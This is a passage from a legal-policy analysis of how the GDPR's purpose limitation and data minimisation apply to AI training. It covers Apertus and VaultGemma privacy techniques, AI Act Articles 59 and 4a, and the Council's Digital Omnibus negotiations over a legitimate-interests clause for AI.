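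Later rulings have not filled this gap. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application for lack of urgency. The Munich Higher Regional Court (OLG München) took a stricter view in its *Endurteil v. 18.12.2025* (2025), though that case was not about AI training. The court held that processing personal data through third-party tools without consent or a sufficiently limited purpose breached data minimisation, and that €250 could be appropriate compensation for the loss of control.

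### Training with less personal data

Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, argue that many systems could use much less data than they do. Their evidence comes mainly from personalisation, such as recommending films. In earlier experiments with colleagues, they found that a recommender could often use only part of a user's history without a substantial loss of accuracy, though accuracy fell more for some users than for others.

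Evidence from recommender systems does not transfer directly to language models. A recommender needs data about the person it serves, but once it has enough ratings, more of them add little information about that person's taste. A language model rarely needs data about any particular private individual, but it benefits from a wide range of text. Reflection's heavy filtering for Beam is more relevant because it shows that a developer does not need everything it can collect. However, well-written text about people can still pass a quality filter.

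Apertus is a more direct test. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released this language model in September 2025 in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They used three relevant techniques.

The first was to honour opt-outs retroactively. If a website blocked AI crawlers in early 2025, the team also removed its pages from older crawls. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without such pages. General knowledge hardly suffered, but performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine fell when the training data excluded major publishers. Opt-outs are an imperfect substitute for minimisation, however, because the website's operator makes the choice, and the people whose data appears on its pages may know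 nothing about it.

The second was to replace personal details in recognisable formats, such as email addresses and bank account numbers, with placeholders. This does little harm to the model, which can learn how an email works without anyone's real address. But it doesn't remove names and life stories, which have no fixed format.

The third was the Goldfish loss, a training rule that leaves some tokens out of the score the model tries to improve. The model still reads these tokens, but it gets no reward for predicting them, so it struggles to reproduce a long passage exactly. The team left out about 2% of tokens and reported strong suppression of verbatim recall without a loss on ordinary tasks. The method is less suited to short personal details. If the omissions are effectively random, the chance that all ten tokens of a phone number stay in the score is

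$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

Apertus shows that a developer can build a capable model within these limits. It does not show that the strongest commercial models would lose no capability under them, because their developers use different data and far more computing power.

Google's VaultGemma, also from September 2025, offers a stronger guarantee at a higher price. Google trained this model of 1 billion parameters with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example, and any set of possible results *S*,

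$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget ε limits how much one training example can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. δ allows for a very small probability that this limit fails. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so adding or removing one example can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. The training program achieves this by capping each example's influence on the weights and then adding random noise.

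Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of training passages. But it reported that the model performed roughly like ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of similar size, scored about 40%. The gap was smaller on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where VaultGemma scored about 68% and Gemma 3 about 74%. Whether VaultGemma is an adequate alternative therefore depends on its intended use.

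The guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If someone appears in ten sequences, their combined budget rises to 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, which is hardly a limit. Google still collected and processed the entire training corpus. Differential privacy can help a developer show that its model is anonymous, which addresses the part of M4 about the weights, but it does not reduce the amount of personal data used in training.

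### The case for large datasets

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, financed by the firm and more than 85 member companies. CIPL (2025) argues that data minimisation limits unnecessary data rather than volume, and that a large dataset can comply "provided that each data point serves a legitimate and necessary purpose". Taken literally, this is the record-by-record test that the Cologne court declined to apply. But CIPL's practical checklist for developers covers categories and volume, with questions about how removing data affects performance and whether the benefit of adding more levels off.

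CIPL reports that CNIL also permits large volumes of data, provided that developers estimate how much they need, select and clean the data, and keep the amount proportionate to the purpose. CNIL refused a pharmaceutical company's request for the records of all active patients at the medical centres taking part in a prostate cancer study, finding it disproportionate because most of the patients did not have the disease.

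That example also shows why the argument is weak for general-purpose models. CNIL could tell which patients were irrelevant because the study had a narrow purpose. A general-purpose model has no narrow purpose against which to judge relevance, so "necessary" excludes very little. CIPL makes the problem worse by arguing that developers often learn which data are relevant only during testing. The ICO, by contrast, does not accept that data might be useful later as a reason to process more of it.

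Data minimisation still excludes some personal data. A chatbot does not need anyone's real bank account number, and a developer that leaves such numbers in the training data when a simple filter would remove them has no good defence. M3 is therefore true of identifiers like these, but it is much less certain for names and personal stories in news reports, biographies and forums, where the details often help make the text useful.

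For these harder classes, Article 5(2) requires the developer to provide the evidence. Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest a practical way to do this, by training small models with and without a class of text and comparing them. Small models may not predict exactly what a large one would lose, but the results would give a regulator better evidence than the general claim that training needs a lot of data.

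## Laws that allow data to be reused for AI, and the objections to them

A specific law can exempt a controller from the compatibility test, and the EU can also amend the GDPR itself. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and models, now contains two provisions that make personal data easier to use for AI. Article 59 was in the original Act, and the AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026, added Article 4a. The AI Omnibus is one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The other half, the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR, and the EU institutions are still negotiating it.

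### Reuse in a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer builds and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 59* sets out the rule on personal data as it stood on 27 July 2026. In the sandbox, developers may use data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose, provided that the system safeguards a substantial public interest in at least one of these areas:

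- public safety and public health, including diagnosis and treatment
- environmental protection, biodiversity and climate change
- energy sustainability
- the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks
- the efficiency and quality of public administration and public services.

Suppose a hospital wants to build a tumour-detection tool from former patients' scans. It may use the scans only if it needs them to meet one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy, and could not meet that requirement effectively with anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data. The hospital must keep the scans in an isolated environment that only authorised staff can access, and monitor for high risks to the patients. It may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside, or let the processing lead to decisions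 about the patients. It must delete the data at the end.

Article 59 therefore relaxes purpose limitation but is strict about data minimisation. The hospital cannot justify using the scans by saying that more data would make a better product, because the data must be necessary for meeting the Act's requirements.

In the 2021 proposal this provision was Article 54, and its public-interest uses included law enforcement. In August of that year, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, objected in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021). It asked legislators to remove "the exemption to the principle of purpose limitation" in Article 54(1)(a) for innovative AI in sandboxes "for uses in the criminal justice context". But it called the exemption as a whole dangerous, and cited a joint opinion in which the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor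 (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions, pointed to a possible mismatch with the GDPR's rules on further processing. EDRi also feared that lighter rules for law enforcement would tempt governments to hand administrative tasks to the police, and so to criminalise people from marginalised groups, such as migrants.

The final Act partly meets the demand. Law enforcement no longer appears in the general list. Under Article 59(2), police can process personal data in a sandbox only if a specific EU or national law provides for it, and the other conditions still apply, including the ban on decisions affecting the people in the data. The AI Act alone therefore does not let a police force train a system on old case files, but a national parliament can still pass a law that does, which EDRi wanted to rule out. The public summary of each project may also omit sensitive operational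 data about law enforcement. "Public safety" remains in the general list, which may lead to disputes about the boundary between it and "public security" in Article 59(2).

None of this permits the general training of foundation models. A general-purpose model does not specifically serve any of the listed interests, and its developer could hardly show that each class of scraped data was necessary to meet a requirement for high-risk systems. Releasing the model could also break the sandbox rules if its weights contained personal data. A public authority might use Article 59 to adapt an existing model to a task such as processing benefit claims, but the article would not make the model's original training lawful.

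### Sensitive data for detecting bias

A developer has to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether a recruitment tool rejects them more often than others. This is usually health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR normally forbids the developer to process. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that deploy AI, providers of systems that are not high-risk, and providers and deployers of AI models.

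EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, acknowledges that Article 4a has safeguards, including a necessity requirement, limits on reuse, security measures, pseudonymisation, deletion and documentation. The paper still calls the exception worrying, for three reasons. Pseudonymisation gives weak protection to detailed sensitive data, because recent research shows that advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to systems outside the high-risk category, so regulators will find misuse harder to detect. And the exception could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development.

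The objection to pseudonymisation is fair but limited, because a developer must also secure the data and delete them. The gap in oversight is a stronger objection. The GDPR still applies, so data protection authorities can investigate, but they may not know which of the many ordinary AI systems to look at. In their joint opinion on the AI Omnibus, the EDPB and the EDPS accepted the aim of correcting bias but wanted lawmakers to limit the exception to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. That limit would have reduced the number of systems that authorities need to watch.

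EDRi also lists sandboxes among the areas where it says the AI Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards, but does not explain why. The AI Act Service Desk shows no amendment to Article 59, so the complaint presumably concerns other sandbox rules.

For a foundation model, Article 4a is useful mainly in testing. A developer could collect test cases labelled by religion or ethnicity and check whether the model treats the groups differently. It could not use the article to keep scraped medical histories in its pre-training corpus just to improve the model's knowledge.

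### How the legitimate interests clause left the Data Omnibus and came back

The EDPB already accepts that AI developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests. The Commission proposed to write this into the GDPR as a new Article 88c, which would cover the development and operation of AI.

The proposal then went to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Cyprus, which chaired the talks in the first half of 2026, initially kept the clause but dropped it from its second draft in April. In an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Cypriot presidency wrote that data protection authorities had already confirmed the point, so the clause brought no "added value or further legal certainty". The GDPR applies to any technology, and several governments were concerned that an article about AI would depart from that neutrality. Latvia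 had made this point in March, in comments included in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Another concern was that singling out one legal basis could suggest that it ranks above the others, although controllers are responsible for choosing the right one.

Agence Europe (2026) reported that the governments had gone further than the EDPB and the EDPS, whose February joint opinion favoured the clause if it came with safeguards.

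Some governments wanted Article 88c reinstated. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), a collection of written comments, records that on 15 June Germany urged Cyprus to reintroduce it "subject to the deletion of the last clause". This probably refers to the unconditional right to object at the end of the Commission's text. Czechia called the article's return essential. Industry was also dissatisfied with the drafts, and a joint appeal of 24 June, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), asked the Council not to put speed before competitiveness. According to the Czech trade association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council then took the item off its agenda because several governments wanted more time.

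Ireland took over the presidency in July and revived the clause as Article 88bis. After the text leaked in September, ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, published *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), which urged governments to reject the clause on behalf of students and educators. The governments still included Article 88bis in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October.

The proposal is not yet law. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Stroebele Romero described the camps in the European Parliament as still far apart in early October. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

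### What the two versions require

The Commission's Article 88c kept the balancing test, with particular attention to children, and did not apply where another law explicitly requires consent. It also required developers to:

- minimise data when choosing sources and during training and testing
- protect against disclosure of personal data left in the model
- give people more information about the processing
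- offer an unconditional right to object.

According to KIberblick's summary, Article 88bis allows controllers to rely on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to process personal data when they develop and operate AI. The privacy group noyb writes in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that, as safeguards, the Council added references to Article 21 of the GDPR, on the right to object, and Article 24, on the measures a controller must take to comply. As noyb points out, both articles would apply without the references.

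The greatest loss for individuals is the right to object without giving a reason, which the Commission's version would have granted. Under Article 21, someone who objects to processing based on legitimate interests must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller can refuse if it demonstrates compelling reasons to continue. A novelist who objects only because they dislike the idea of AI training might fail. Losing the duty to minimise data matters less, because Article 5 already imposes one.

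Cyprus had warned that an unconditional right could be technically difficult to implement. This applies to finished models, but much less to a platform that asks its users before training starts.

### Legal certainty or a blank cheque

The Commission wants simpler rules that make Europe more competitive while keeping high standards, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. KIberblick notes that AI providers' reliance on legitimate interests has been legally contested, and that the new article would write it into the statute. The International Center for Law & Economics made a similar case to the Commission. In Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), it calls the AI provisions "a necessary legislative settlement" of open questions. The EDPB's opinions guide national authorities, but a court can disagree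 with them, so a statute would give developers more certainty.

noyb believes the clause would do far more than confirm current practice. It reads Article 88bis as assuming automatically that an AI company's interests override people's rights, including those of people who have never been its customers. On this reading, Google, Meta and Microsoft could use decades of chats and posts with almost no limits, provided that they did so "in the context of AI". noyb also expects large American companies to benefit most, because few European firms have comparable data or capital.

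The clause's effect depends on which part of the legitimate interests test it would settle. If it only confirms that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, it settles a step that regulators already accept. Developers would still have to show that the processing was necessary and that people's rights did not outweigh the developers' interest, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. If the clause also decided the balance in developers' favour, it would provide much more certainty, but noyb's criticism would then be largely right. Supporters therefore can't easily promise both that the clause will remove the uncertainty and that it will leave people's protection unchanged. KIberblick's summary suggests the narrower reading, because Article 6(1)(f) itself contains the necessity and balancing requirements.

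EDRi makes a more cautious version of noyb's objection. Its *Assessment of the first draft*, a response to the Council's February text, recommended deleting Article 88c entirely because the article "risks creating a presumption" that large-scale reuse of data for AI is legitimate. A presumption could influence a regulator or judge in a close case, though it would not abolish the balancing test. EDRi thinks the existing legal bases are flexible enough.

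A milder option would be to mention AI in a recital, which explains a law but creates no rule of its own. The GDPR already does this for direct marketing, which only its recitals mention as a possible legitimate interest. However, Germany told the Council that a recital on AI would work only together with Article 88c.

Some of the people legal certainty is supposed to help oppose the proposal. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed it, though this is a small survey of one sector in one country. Kitson also describes the proposal as allowing AI development without consent. The GDPR's legitimate interests basis can already allow this, so some respondents may have been objecting to the existing law.

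### Leftover sensitive data

The Data Omnibus would also add an exception to Article 9's ban on processing special categories of data. This exception is for sensitive data that a developer did not want, whereas Article 4a covers sensitive data used deliberately. A large crawl will pick up some posts about illnesses or religious beliefs, and under the 2023 judgment against Meta these could bring the whole dataset under the ban.

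The Council's drafts set out what the developer must do, in order:

1. Take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting sensitive data.
2. Remove any that it finds.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, protect the data instead.

In April, Cyprus limited the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, in line with the joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS. A company that set out to collect medical records could not use the exception. By June, governments were discussing whether the effort must be "manifestly" disproportionate, and Czechia objected that the GDPR does not use that term.

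A provision in the GDPR would be a more secure foundation for such an exception than the search-engine analogy in the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines.

EDRi objects that sensitive data could stay in AI systems. That is true, and for trained models the third step may become the usual one. It would make sense to judge the effort of removal separately for the corpus, where a developer can delete a document fairly easily. EDRi's recommendation is harder to understand, because it prefers the Commission's proposal as "more protective" while admitting that the Council's February draft was stricter.

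### Whether any of this would loosen Article 5

Article 88bis would not by itself loosen purpose limitation or data minimisation, because a legal basis does not replace these principles. A developer relying on it would still have to specify a purpose and leave out data that training does not need. A social network that wanted to train a chatbot on posts from 2012 would still be subject to the compatibility test. noyb overlooks this when it predicts that companies could use old data almost without limits.

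The network might reply that Article 88bis is a law that allows reuse, so Article 6(4) exempts that reuse from the compatibility test. Article 59 counts against this argument, because it expressly covers data "lawfully collected for other purposes" and attaches detailed conditions to their reuse, while a clause that only names a legal basis for AI does neither. The final text could prevent the argument by stating that Article 5 and the compatibility test continue to apply.

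Another part of the Data Omnibus deals directly with purpose limitation. The GDPR already treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, and the Commission proposed to add that this holds "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". Cyprus removed these words in February and restored them in April, together with a definition of scientific research. It requires research to be independent, contribute to the public interest and to knowledge, follow a systematic method and produce results that others can verify. Most commercial training would probably fail the last requirement. But Germany complained in June that the text did not do enough to include commercial research. If legislators widened the definition, more developers could avoid the compatibility test, which would loosen purpose limitation far more clearly than Article 88bis would.

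EDRi would tighten purpose limitation instead. It argues that training is "intrinsically linked" to the purpose for which a system is deployed, so developers should not treat training as a purpose of its own. This works for a tumour detector, which has one use, but it would require developers of a general-purpose model to name its uses in advance, which they cannot do. EDRi's argument also contradicts the ICO's view that developing a model and developing an application are different purposes. If EDRi is right, P3 is true and even a list of capabilities like the one CNIL accepts would not be enough.

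The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would count as personal only for an organisation that could realistically identify someone from it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. The Commission's change would have made little difference to scraped web pages, because they are full of names. But a developer that bought pseudonymised chat logs and had no realistic way to identify the users could have treated the logs as outside the GDPR, so neither purpose limitation nor data minimisation would have applied to training on them.
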